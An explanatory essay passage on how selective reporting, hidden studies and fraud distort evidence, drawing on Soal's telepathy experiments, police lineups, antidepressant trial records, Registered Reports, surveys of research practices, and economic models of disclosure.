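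Suppose the prior probability of deception was only one in a million. Deception is then 10,000 times as probable as telepathy before and throughout the experiment, however long it lasts. At Stewart's success rate, deception becomes as likely as chance after about 1,600 guesses, and its probability reaches 99.99% by 3,300 guesses. The probability of telepathy rises to one in 10,000 and stays there for the remaining 34,000 guesses.

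In this calculation, better data never make telepathy less likely, unlike the extra witnesses in a lineup. Better data would make it less likely if the results were better than a telepath could plausibly manage. A person with a weak gift would almost never get all 100 cards right, but a cheat could do it easily. Jaynes quotes Laplace's remark that people who tell of miracles reduce the belief they hope to inspire, because their stories make error or lying so probable.

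The same reasoning can lead people to reject the truth. Jaynes says that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, until scientists studied the stones that fell at L'Aigle in 1803. Other researchers also didn't believe Jaynes and his student G. L. Bretthorst at first, when their new method of analysing signals improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought they would have believed a 50% improvement at once. He and Bretthorst convinced them by giving away the programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

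Leaving out bad days would have been enough to produce Stewart's score. Soal's score sheets had columns of 25 guesses. If Stewart had guessed at random and Soal had thrown away every column with fewer than five correct answers, the remaining columns would have averaged 25.4%. To end up with 1,484 columns, he would have had to discard about 1,080.

### Complete records and independent methods

Soal's experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton, seemed to make both selection and fraud impossible. According to Scott's *S.G. Soal* (1988), the 40 sessions had many witnesses, and after each one the experimenters copied out the score sheets and posted the copies to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. This would have made it hard to lose a bad session, but it could not stop someone from changing the numbers before they were copied. One participant reported seeing Soal turn ones into fours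 and fives. In 1973 Scott and P. Haskell found statistical signs of these changes in three sessions, and in 1978 B. Markwick found that the target sequences contained extra digits, nearly all of which matched Shackleton's guesses.

According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, Markwick later found that most of the sheets in the Stewart records were copies Soal had made in the 1950s, with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. She also found that on the few originals, some of the digits that produced hits had odd ink or alignment, as if Soal had written them in later.

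Shared flaws and hidden studies both weaken evidence because they make an impressive result more likely than the claimed effect would. Selective reporting produces an unbroken row of successes more reliably than honest tests of a working drug do. Similarly, ten witnesses are about 240 times as likely to be unanimous with a biased lineup as with a fair one that includes a guilty suspect.

The remedies differ, however. A list of every study would reveal that the three successes came from 60 attempts, but a complete list of witnesses wouldn't reveal a biased lineup, because no witness is missing. Successes from different laboratories don't solve the problem of hidden studies, since each laboratory may have its own file drawer, but using separate sources can help a lot when the problem is a shared flaw. In the model with a 1% failure rate, six unanimous witnesses to one lineup favour guilt by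 4.7 to 1. If the police instead have two officers build separate lineups with different fillers, and show each lineup to three of the witnesses, the ratio is about 230 to 1.

This assumes the two lineups don't share a flaw. If the suspect happens to look like the culprit, new fillers won't help, and the police need a different kind of evidence, such as fingerprints. But physical evidence can have shared flaws too. *Why too much evidence can be a bad thing* recounts how police found the same woman's DNA at about 15 crime scenes in France, Germany and Austria and spent years looking for her. She worked at the factory that made their cotton swabs and had accidentally contaminated them. More swabs from that factory could only have strengthened the case against her, but clean ones from another supplier would have undone it.

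For the prime numbers, the equivalent is a second computer. If faults in the two machines are independent, the chance that both have the fatal fault in the same month is about 7 in 10²⁶. Independent testing was less helpful with Soal's subjects. Gaither Pratt tested Stewart in the United States and found only chance results, but Stewart had reportedly lost her powers by then, so believers could attribute the failure to that.

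Police lineups can have both problems at once. Steblay and Wells cite a 2013 survey in which 37% of American police agencies admitted that they write no report when a witness doesn't pick the suspect. A court may therefore hear about three witnesses who chose the defendant and never learn of four who didn't. Reporting every lineup would solve this but wouldn't fix badly chosen fillers. Showing the photographs one at a time may help with those. In the real cases that Steblay and Wells studied, witnesses picked the suspect from biased lineups almost twice as often when they saw all the photographs together as when they saw them one at a time.

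## How common is selective reporting?

The calculations so far have assumed a probability, such as 3% or 10%, that a researcher hides failures. The best measurements come from two places where someone had a list of the studies before anyone knew the results.

### Studies on a complete list

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Researchers compete for places, and the programme keeps an archive of the experiments it has run. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced what happened to 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers, then wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found none.

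| Did the data support the authors' hypotheses? | Share of experiments | Share of these published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All or most of them | 41% | about 60% |
| Mixed results | 37% | about 50% |
| Few or none (null results) | 22% | 20% |

Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null experiments. Once they had written a paper, its results made no significant difference to whether it was published, so most of the filtering happened before any editor saw a paper. If null results are published a third as often as strong ones, a reader with several published studies of the same effect should divide each likelihood ratio by about 2.4 (at 80% power), instead of the 16 that would apply if null results were never published.

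Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written a paper on their null experiments. Fifteen thought null results had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. The first 24 reported nothing, which misleads readers only if other people are studying the same effect. The last two did on a small scale what the researcher behind row B did. Their experiments make up about 4% of the null experiments, and some of the researchers who sent no explanation may have done the same.

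Franco and colleagues think publication bias is probably no milder elsewhere in social science. The researchers they studied had won a competition to get their data, so they had more reason than most to publish whatever they found.

A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. *Review Finds Improved Transparency Among Antidepressant Drug Trials* (Lennon, 2022) reports that 94% of the published trials looked positive, but only 51% of all 74 were positive.

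*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier analysis with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. About half the trials in each analysis had succeeded, and journals reported nearly all of these successes accurately. Journals reported 47% of the newer failed trials as failures, up from 11% of the older ones.

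About 23 of the 74 older trials were never published, and nearly all of those were failures. Journals reported only four of the 37 failures as failures and published about ten others as if the drug had worked. Publishing a failure as a success does more harm than not publishing it. If researchers test each drug only once, leaving failures unpublished doesn't weaken the evidence from the published successes. But if researchers report ten of every 37 failures as successes, and do so equally often for good and useless drugs, an apparent success favours the drug by less than 3 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

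Two newer trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show how non-significant results can be reported as a significant one. Neither trial was significant by the analysis the company had planned, and pooling them by that analysis gives a p-value of 0.27. The company's researchers published both trials in one article and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which made the pooled result significant. They reported that result in the abstract but did not give the separate, non-significant results until the fifth page of the results section.

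For another drug, vilazodone, journals published two successful trials and none of the five failures. At 80% power, two successes alone favour a drug by 256 to 1, but two successes and five failures count against it by about 9 to 1. If the power was only 50%, the seven trials together favour it by 4 to 1. These calculations exaggerate the problem somewhat, because both successful trials used 40 mg, while three of the five failed trials gave nobody more than 20 mg.

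The published results made the older drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's files did (0.41 standard deviations against 0.31). For the newer drugs, the gap was half as large (0.29 against 0.24). This smaller gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the agency had clearly approved, but they point out that the agency approves doses because they succeeded in trials.

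Journals' reporting of antidepressant trials probably improved. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory. Companies published every trial of the two most recently approved drugs and reported them all accurately. But the sample included only 15 failed trials, so the true rate of honest reporting could easily be anywhere from 25% to 70%. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, so a single company's decisions could have changed the figure a lot. Turner and colleagues add that the government has not collected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law.

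### When the journal decides before the results are in

Psychology has no regulator that keeps a complete record of its studies, but some of its journals offer a format called a *Registered Report*. The journal reviews a study's plan before anyone collects data and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This gives authors and editors little reason to hide a result that doesn't support the hypothesis.

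*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) describes a 2021 comparison by Scheel and colleagues. The data supported a paper's first hypothesis in 96% of standard psychology papers but only 44% of Registered Reports, or up to 50% depending on how the researchers treated studies that repeated earlier work.

Part of the gap could come from differences in the hypotheses tested. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for a format that guarantees publication, or use it to repeat findings they already doubt. If studies have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and researchers report everything, 44% support means that about 52% of the hypotheses were true. If 75% of the hypotheses in standard papers were true, full reporting would give 61% support, which would account for a third of the gap. Even if all of them were true, full reporting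 at 80% power would give only 80% support, still below 96%.

If withholding explains the rest of the gap, failures would have to be published about 7% as often as successes to raise the share of successes from 61% to 96%. If it explains the whole gap, the figure is 3.3%, close to the 2.9% and 3.8% that Andrews and Kasy estimated for laboratory experiments in economics using quite different methods.

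Withholding may not be the whole explanation, though, since p-hacking turns some failures into successes and authors sometimes rewrite a hypothesis to fit the data. O'Mahony looked for signs of rewriting in 12 standard papers and 12 Registered Reports, and found them only in the standard papers.

Scheel's team found their standard papers by searching for a stock phrase about testing hypotheses, and most came from journals that did not publish Registered Reports. O'Mahony matched papers more closely, comparing each of 170 Registered Reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis in a paper. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in a standard paper.

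A difference in hypotheses could just about explain this smaller gap, but only if 97% of the hypotheses in standard papers were true and the studies had 80% power. At 50% power, which many psychologists think is nearer the average, no difference in hypotheses could explain the full gap. If the gap comes entirely from withholding, researchers reported failed hypotheses in standard papers about a fifth as often as they would have in Registered Reports. That rate is much higher than the 3.3% for first hypotheses, perhaps because researchers are more willing to report that minor hypotheses failed when the main one succeeded.

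These counts involve judgement. O’Mahony knew which papers were Registered Reports while classifying them, and many authors in both formats stated their hypotheses so vaguely that it was hard to tell whether the data supported them.

Registering a plan without a journal's promise to publish is a weaker safeguard. O'Mahony notes that researchers often depart from such plans, usually without being held to account. Registering a plan this way also doesn't make editors any more willing to publish a null result.

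### What researchers admit

In the best-known survey on the subject, from 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities to ask whether they had ever done each of ten things, from leaving out measurements to inventing data. Of these, 2,155 answered anonymously. To encourage honesty, the researchers promised some respondents a larger donation to a charity of their choice if their answers scored higher for truthfulness. The scoring formula compares people's own answers with their guesses about everyone else's.

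Fox, Honeycutt and Jussim (2022), in *Better Understanding the Population Size and Stigmatization of Psychologists*, set the American answers beside those from an Italian version of the survey:

| Has the respondent ever ... | US, no incentive | US, with incentive | Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 47.9% |
| checked for significance, then decided whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
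| stopped early on getting the hoped-for result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| selectively reported studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| decided whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 39.7% |
| falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The incentive had little effect on how often respondents admitted to practices they considered defensible, such as collecting more data. It had a larger effect on admissions of stopping early and falsifying data. This suggests people had been denying practices they were ashamed of, and even the higher figures may be too low.

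Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, think that readers have read far too much into the figures. Their main objection is that the figures count someone who has used a questionable practice once in a career the same as someone who uses it every month. If 60% of researchers have ever left out a measure, and each did so in a tenth of their studies, it happened in about 6% of studies.

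They also found several questions ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs more analyses than fit in an article might truthfully admit to leaving out measures. Almost anyone who has run pilot studies would have to admit to reporting only the studies that worked.

Fiedler and Schwarz reworded seven of the questions and asked 1,138 German psychologists all ten. They also asked anyone who admitted a practice what percentage of their published findings they had used it in. The resulting rates were far lower than the American ones. Fox and colleagues report that the German rate for leaving out measures was under 10%.

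John's team also had some evidence on how often people used these practices. They gave 133 people at a conference a longer list of practices, and let some of them answer "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" instead of yes or no. Of the admissions on that scale, 64% were "once or twice" and 10% were "frequently". People given the scale also admitted to more practices (6.0 out of 25 on average, against 3.8 for those answering yes or no), so some of those who answered "no" in the main survey had probably used the practice once or twice.

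In late 2017, Fox and colleagues surveyed American psychologists with permanent or tenure-track posts, and about 18% admitted to at least one of the nine practices other than falsifying data in the previous 12 months. The 2012 survey asked about whole careers, and 94% of those who had the incentive and finished the questionnaire admitted to at least one of the ten. The two figures are compatible. If a random 18% of researchers did one of these things each year, 94% would have done so within 14 years. The same people probably do it repeatedly, so the career figure should rise more slowly than that. Only 9% of the people Fox and colleagues emailed completed a survey, and those who did may not be typical.

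Some of the most widely admitted practices harm readers more than others. Collecting more data after checking for significance leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged if the researcher reports all the data. If a reader knows only that the result was significant, and the researcher checked just twice, the ratio falls only from 16 to between 10 and 12. Leaving out whole studies of the same effect can do far more damage, and half of the American psychologists who were given an incentive to answer honestly admitted to some version of it.

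### From a field to a single paper

Rates of selective reporting differ a great deal between fields. The next table combines the figures above with Andrews and Kasy's for economics and Cai, Pernoud and Xu's for studies of nudges. The last column applies each rate to three published studies of one drug, each with a p-value of 0.01 and 80% power. With full reporting, the three studies together would favour the drug by 3,200 to 1.

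| Body of research | How often failures reach print, relative to successes | Likelihood ratio for the three studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey experiments in the American archive | 33% | 240 |
| Studies of nudges | 8% | 12 |
| First hypotheses in psychology papers | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Laboratory experiments in economics | 2.9% | 2.9 |

The psychology figure is the least secure, since it blames the whole gap between standard papers and Registered Reports on withholding.

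According to Replication Index, Tyner and colleagues reported in 2026 that only about half of the significant claims they examined held up when someone repeated the study. If the repeats had 80% power, about 60% of the claims were true. Suppose that half of the hypotheses researchers test are true, as the Registered Reports suggest. Then a published significant result raises the odds that a hypothesis is true from 1:1 to only 1.5:1, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 16. If the repeats had only 60% power, the ratio is 4.5.

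A 50% replication rate could have causes other than selective reporting. *A brief review of research that questions the impact of questionable research* collects work suggesting that p-hacking, publication bias and similar practices may not be the best explanation for failed replications. One alternative is that researchers mostly test hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. If only one hypothesis in 12 were true, about half of positive findings would replicate even if all results were reported honestly. But then only about 11% of Registered Reports would support their hypotheses, and the actual share is four times as high. Unlikely hypotheses may still explain part of the replication rate, especially in fields with few Registered Reports.

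Field-wide rates also count researchers who merely lost interest in a topic, but a reader of one paper mostly needs to know whether its authors hid failed tests of the same effect. The surveys allow a rough guess. If half of psychologists have selectively reported studies, and each did so in a tenth of their papers, then 5% of papers are affected. That is more than the 3% suspicion of selective reporting above which the mixed p-values became stronger evidence than the three p-values of 0.01.

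That crossover assumed a researcher who would run as many studies as it took to get three successes, but most people who admit to leaving out a study have probably done nothing so extreme. If a researcher runs up to four studies and shows the three that worked, the results still favour the drug by about 1,300 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 for the mixed row. If 5% of researchers are selective and the rest report everything, the three successes favour the drug by about 600 to 1 when the selective ones would run at most ten studies, about 110 to 1 when they would run up to 20, and 8 to 1 when they would never give up. The surveys asked psychologists whether they had left studies out, and the German one asked how often, but they didn't ask how many studies were left out each time.

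## Can readers correct for what they are not shown?

Authors rarely say how many studies they left out of a paper. Economists have studied the same problem in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In the simplest case, buyers can work out everything a seller tries to hide.

### Why silence can be bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He can say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but he can't lie.

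Suppose that sellers with fewer than 50 apples in a box leave it unlabelled, hoping that buyers will assume it is average. Buyers who realise this will expect about 25 apples in an unlabelled box, so any seller with more than 25 does better to label theirs. Once those sellers do, buyers expect only about 12 apples in the remaining unlabelled boxes, and so on until only the empty boxes have no label. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Buyers can also take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

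Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same for a salesman with many pieces of evidence, who can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The salesman can always show everything, so he will hide something only if buyers then value the product at least as highly as they would with all the evidence. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if hiding evidence never lowers their estimate, it can never raise it.

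If everyone knows that a researcher has finished one trial of a drug and she publishes nothing, readers should therefore assume the worst. Unravelling fails when readers aren't sure there was a trial. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* traces this point to a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, in which a seller may have no evidence and can't prove he has none. Suppose that one apple seller in ten hasn't counted his apples, and buyers can't tell which. A seller who has counted 20 apples can then pass for one who hasn't. Buyers will expect about 24 apples in an unlabelled box, and sellers who have counted fewer than 24 will keep quiet.

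The figure is 41 if half of the sellers haven't counted and 9 if only one in a hundred hasn't. Later models vary the kind of evidence, but according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails in all of them for this reason. It also fails when disclosure is costly, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes, and writing up a failed study can take months.

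Frankel and Kasy (2018), in *Which findings should be published?*, give a formula for what readers should conclude from silence when a study may never have happened. If *q* is the probability that someone ran the study, then:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − *q* × chance of publication if the effect is real) / (1 − *q* × chance of publication if it is not)

Suppose that journals publish all significant results and no others, and that a reader finds no published study of an effect. If a study would have had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, a reader who is certain that someone ran it should multiply the odds that the effect is real by 0.21. A reader who thinks there was a 50% chance that someone ran it should multiply the odds by 0.62, and one who thinks there was a 10% chance should multiply them by 0.92, which barely changes them.

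### When readers know the number of studies

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of the salesman's evidence. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown.

The same reasoning applies to three p-values of 0.01, if readers know how many studies the researcher ran and that these are the best three. Each hidden study must have had a p-value of 0.01 or more. That happens 44% of the time if the drug works and 99% of the time if it doesn't, so each hidden study multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.44.

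| Studies the researcher ran | Likelihood ratio for the best three, all with p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 630 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.003 |

Readers who know how many pieces of evidence the researcher has can correct for the selection exactly. Milgrom assumed that a buyer could check a salesman's claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how many pieces of evidence the salesman has, which is the usual situation in research, but he did not pursue it.

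### When the best of ten is better than one at random

A selected result can be more informative than an unselected one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a reader who sees one measurement taken at random with a reader who sees the highest of several and knows how many there were. If the errors follow a bell curve, the second reader makes better decisions.

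The chance error in a single z-score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error in the best of ten has an average of 1.54 but a standard deviation of only 0.59, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve doesn't vary much. A reader who knows that there were ten trials can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise measurement than a single trial would give. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, she has to require a z-score of 2.57 instead of 1.645. A drug that would pass a single trial 80% of the time will then pass 99.8% of the time. The extra trials cost money, and she would learn even more from seeing all ten results.

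The advantage depends on how the errors are distributed and how the researcher selects. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, the highest of ten measurements is less informative than one picked at random. Di Tillio and colleagues find that even with bell-curve errors, readers are worse off if they see a measurement only when it passes a cutoff. A researcher who repeats a study until it is significant selects in this way, and readers of her results had to divide by 16.

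Readers also lose the advantage if they don't know how many attempts were made. If a reader thinks a z-score is equally likely to be the only one or the best of ten, her error has a standard deviation of about 1.12, even after she subtracts the average error. The standard deviation would be 1 for a single trial reported whatever its result.

Hiding part of the research process can also change what researchers do. Herresthal (2020) compares a researcher who tests in public with one who tests in private and chooses which results to show. In public, the researcher may stop testing early, even if further tests could benefit both him and the person who acts on the results. Under some conditions, that person does better when the testing is hidden. *False Positives and Transparency* (Libgober, 2022) shows that a reader may prefer not to see some features of an experiment, including ones that add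 bias, because the researcher may compensate by improving features the reader can see. For example, a researcher whose readers suspect flexible analysis might reassure them with a larger sample. Both results depend on readers drawing the right conclusions from what they aren't shown.

### What people do with missing evidence

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people don't infer enough from missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a simple disclosure game. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Players who received no information were not sceptical enough, so the informed players gained by withholding it.

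People also differ in how they treat missing information. Frankel and Kasy describe a 2017 experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which most people either allowed fully for missing information or ignored it completely. More of them allowed for it when the gap was more noticeable or when they had fewer distractions. If readers of research are similar, few of them have the average level of scepticism. If a researcher reported three p-values of 0.01 and hid every failure, a reader who started at even odds and ignored the failures would put the probability that the drug works at 99.97%, while one who allowed for them would put it at 44%.

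In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested two different strategies, withholding evidence and showing only the best of it. One player knew the truth and had 1, 3, 10 or 50 pieces of evidence about it, but could show the other player at most one or three. He wanted her to guess as high as possible, while she wanted to guess correctly. She always knew how many pieces he had.

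The players with evidence mostly showed the best they had, which was better when they had more to choose from. A minority held back high evidence when it would mislead. The guessers became more sceptical as the number of available pieces grew, as theory predicts, but they still guessed too high in every version of the game. Their errors were about the same size whether the other player had withheld evidence or selected it. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

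The experimenters told these guessers how many pieces of evidence there were, an advantage that readers of research lack. Farina and colleagues did this to separate poor reasoning from wrong beliefs about the number. Readers of a journal article can make both mistakes.

Scientists also misjudge results when nobody has hidden anything. In a 2014 blog post, Lakens reported an informal poll of 42 people, 39 of whom worked in science. He asked them to imagine a study with 80% power and even odds that the effect was real, and to name the most likely outcome. The correct answer is a non-significant result for an effect that doesn't exist, at 47.5%. Fifty-nine per cent chose it, and 24% chose a significant result for a real effect. Sixteen people gave their chosen outcome a probability above 50%, which is impossible because each hypothesis had only a 50% chance of being true.

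He then asked how likely the effect was to be real if the study was significant. Eight people calculated the correct answer of 94%, while those who answered by intuition said 57% on average. So these respondents expected too many successes and underestimated how much evidence one success provides. The poll was small, and people chose whether to answer it. But if many scientists expect studies of real effects to succeed nearly every time, they will see one failure in three studies as a bad sign, and researchers will have a reason to hide it. In fact, two successes and one failure make the effect 98% likely to be real.

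### Should journals publish everything?

Journals could remove the problem by publishing every result, but readers have limited time. Frankel and Kasy ask which findings a journal should publish to help the public make good decisions, given that publishing or reading each one takes resources. They conclude that the journal should select findings based on their results, because a finding that changes no one's decision uses resources without any immediate benefit.

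The best rule differs from the usual one, however. Suppose that experts expect a training programme to raise earnings by 5%, give or take 2 percentage points, and a new study has a standard error of 2 points. A result of 5% is significant but doesn't change the experts' estimate. A result of 1% is far from significant but lowers the estimate to 3%. If the government is deciding how much to spend on the programme, the journal should prefer the second result. If the government is deciding only whether to start the programme, and won't start it without new evidence, the journal should publish only results high enough to persuade the government to start it. Frankel and Kasy also find that precise null results can be worth publishing even when they change nothing now, because they can stop people from overreacting to noisy studies later.

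Frankel and Kasy prove that ordinary estimates and confidence intervals are valid for published studies only if the chance of publication doesn't depend on the estimate. That chance can depend on the design, so a journal can favour studies with small standard errors without making the estimates and intervals invalid. If there were no limit on space or attention, Frankel and Kasy would want every result published, and preferably all the raw data.

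Joost de Winter and Riender Happee had gone further in 2013, arguing from simulations that selective publishing can give more accurate estimates than publishing everything. Their simulated journals published only studies that differed significantly from the evidence so far. After 40 publications, the combined estimates had a standard deviation of 0.017, against 0.022 if journals published everything. But researchers had to run about 704 studies to get those 40 publications, as van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014) note in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*. Combining all 704 would have given a standard deviation of about 0.005. When the true effect was zero, ruling out even a small effect took about four studies if journals published everything and about 114 if they published selectively.

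### Who has to make the correction?

The case against reform is strongest if scientists can correct for publication bias themselves. In *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, the philosophers Heesen and Bright (2025) grant that scientists can. They imagine a scientist who knows exactly which results journals publish and applies Bayes' rule without error. Her estimates approach the truth as publications accumulate, even though she never sees the unpublished results.

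She may even prefer the biased literature. Suppose she cares only whether an effect is positive or negative, and reading each study takes her some time. If the effect is one standard error in either direction, a z-score of 0.5 favours the positive direction by only 2.7 to 1, while a z-score of 5 favours it by 22,000 to 1. Heesen and Bright prove that however little time a study takes to read, there is a publication threshold strict enough that she would rather read the one extreme result than every study.

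They think such cases are rare. In their simulations, publishing everything is usually better when the scientist wants to know the size of the effect, unless the burden of reading a study is large compared with the harm from a wrong estimate. The advantage is larger for a reader who takes published results at face value.

Naive readers matter because most of the public benefit of science passes through people outside the field, such as journalists, civil servants and consultants, whom Heesen and Bright call go-betweens. They seldom know how a field decides what to publish, so they can't correct for the results they are not shown. Scientists should therefore accept the burden of reforms such as compulsory preregistration (registering a study's plan before collecting data), even if they would gain little themselves.

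This argument counters critics such as Aba Szollosi and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that better theories would help science more than preregistration would. Better theories might help scientists interpret a biased literature, but they would be little help to a journalist. The argument doesn't show which reform is best, as Heesen and Bright acknowledge. For example, if journals agreed to publish studies before seeing the results, they might favour researchers with established reputations.

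### What each remedy reveals

Remedies differ in how much they tell a reader about the reporting rule. Suppose that a researcher runs ten studies of a drug and publishes the best three, each with a p-value of 0.01. The likelihood ratio depends on what else readers can find out:

| What readers know besides the three results | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, and they assume there were no other studies | 3,200 |
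| There were ten studies, and they assume that she hid only non-significant ones | 0.06 |
| There were ten studies, and she showed the best three | 10 |
| All ten results, if the other seven had p = 0.10 | 6,300 |
| All ten results, if the other seven had p = 0.50 | 0.000001 |

Preregistration can reveal the number of studies and shows which analysis the researcher planned. But readers who know only the number still have to guess the rule for choosing which results to report, and here the evidence is either 10 to 1 for the drug or 17 to 1 against it, depending on which rule they assume. The number is also reliable only if researchers have to register every study. If registration is voluntary, they can run pilot studies without telling anyone and register only the version that worked.

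Selection does almost no harm when it is openly stated. If a researcher writes that she ran ten studies and is reporting the best three, readers know the selection rule. But they usually can't check that her statement is true. Grossman's seller could offer a warranty, whereas readers of a study have to rely on the researcher's honesty or on the records of a funder or ethics committee.

Even so, if nearly all honest researchers included a standard statement that their paper reports every study, its absence could become informative. Suppose that one researcher in ten reports selectively, and that these researchers omit the statement but don't lie. If half of the honest researchers include it, a paper without it has an 18% chance of coming from a selective researcher. If 99% of them include it, the chance is 92%. This is the unravelling argument again, and it fails if selective researchers are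 willing to lie.

Listing every study with its results is the only one of these remedies that makes the reporting rule irrelevant. It also helps naive readers if someone combines the results into one estimate, so that they don't have to read every study. It rarely works when it is voluntary. Lakens and his co-authors published four significant experiments in 2009 and later added a failed replication to PsychFileDrawer, an online archive for such results. In 2014 he thought they were still the only researchers to have posted a failure to replicate their own work there.

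Requiring researchers to show a fixed number of results would do little to reduce distortion. Farina and colleagues note that when people have far more evidence than they can show, they already show as much as they are allowed to, and the distortion comes from their choice of what to show. A ban on selection is hard to enforce because selection is hard to detect.

If researchers must list every study, they may run fewer, as in Herresthal's model, and a few may invent data to avoid reporting a failure. But a complete list would let journals keep choosing the results that matter most for decisions, since anyone who needed an accurate estimate could get it from the list.
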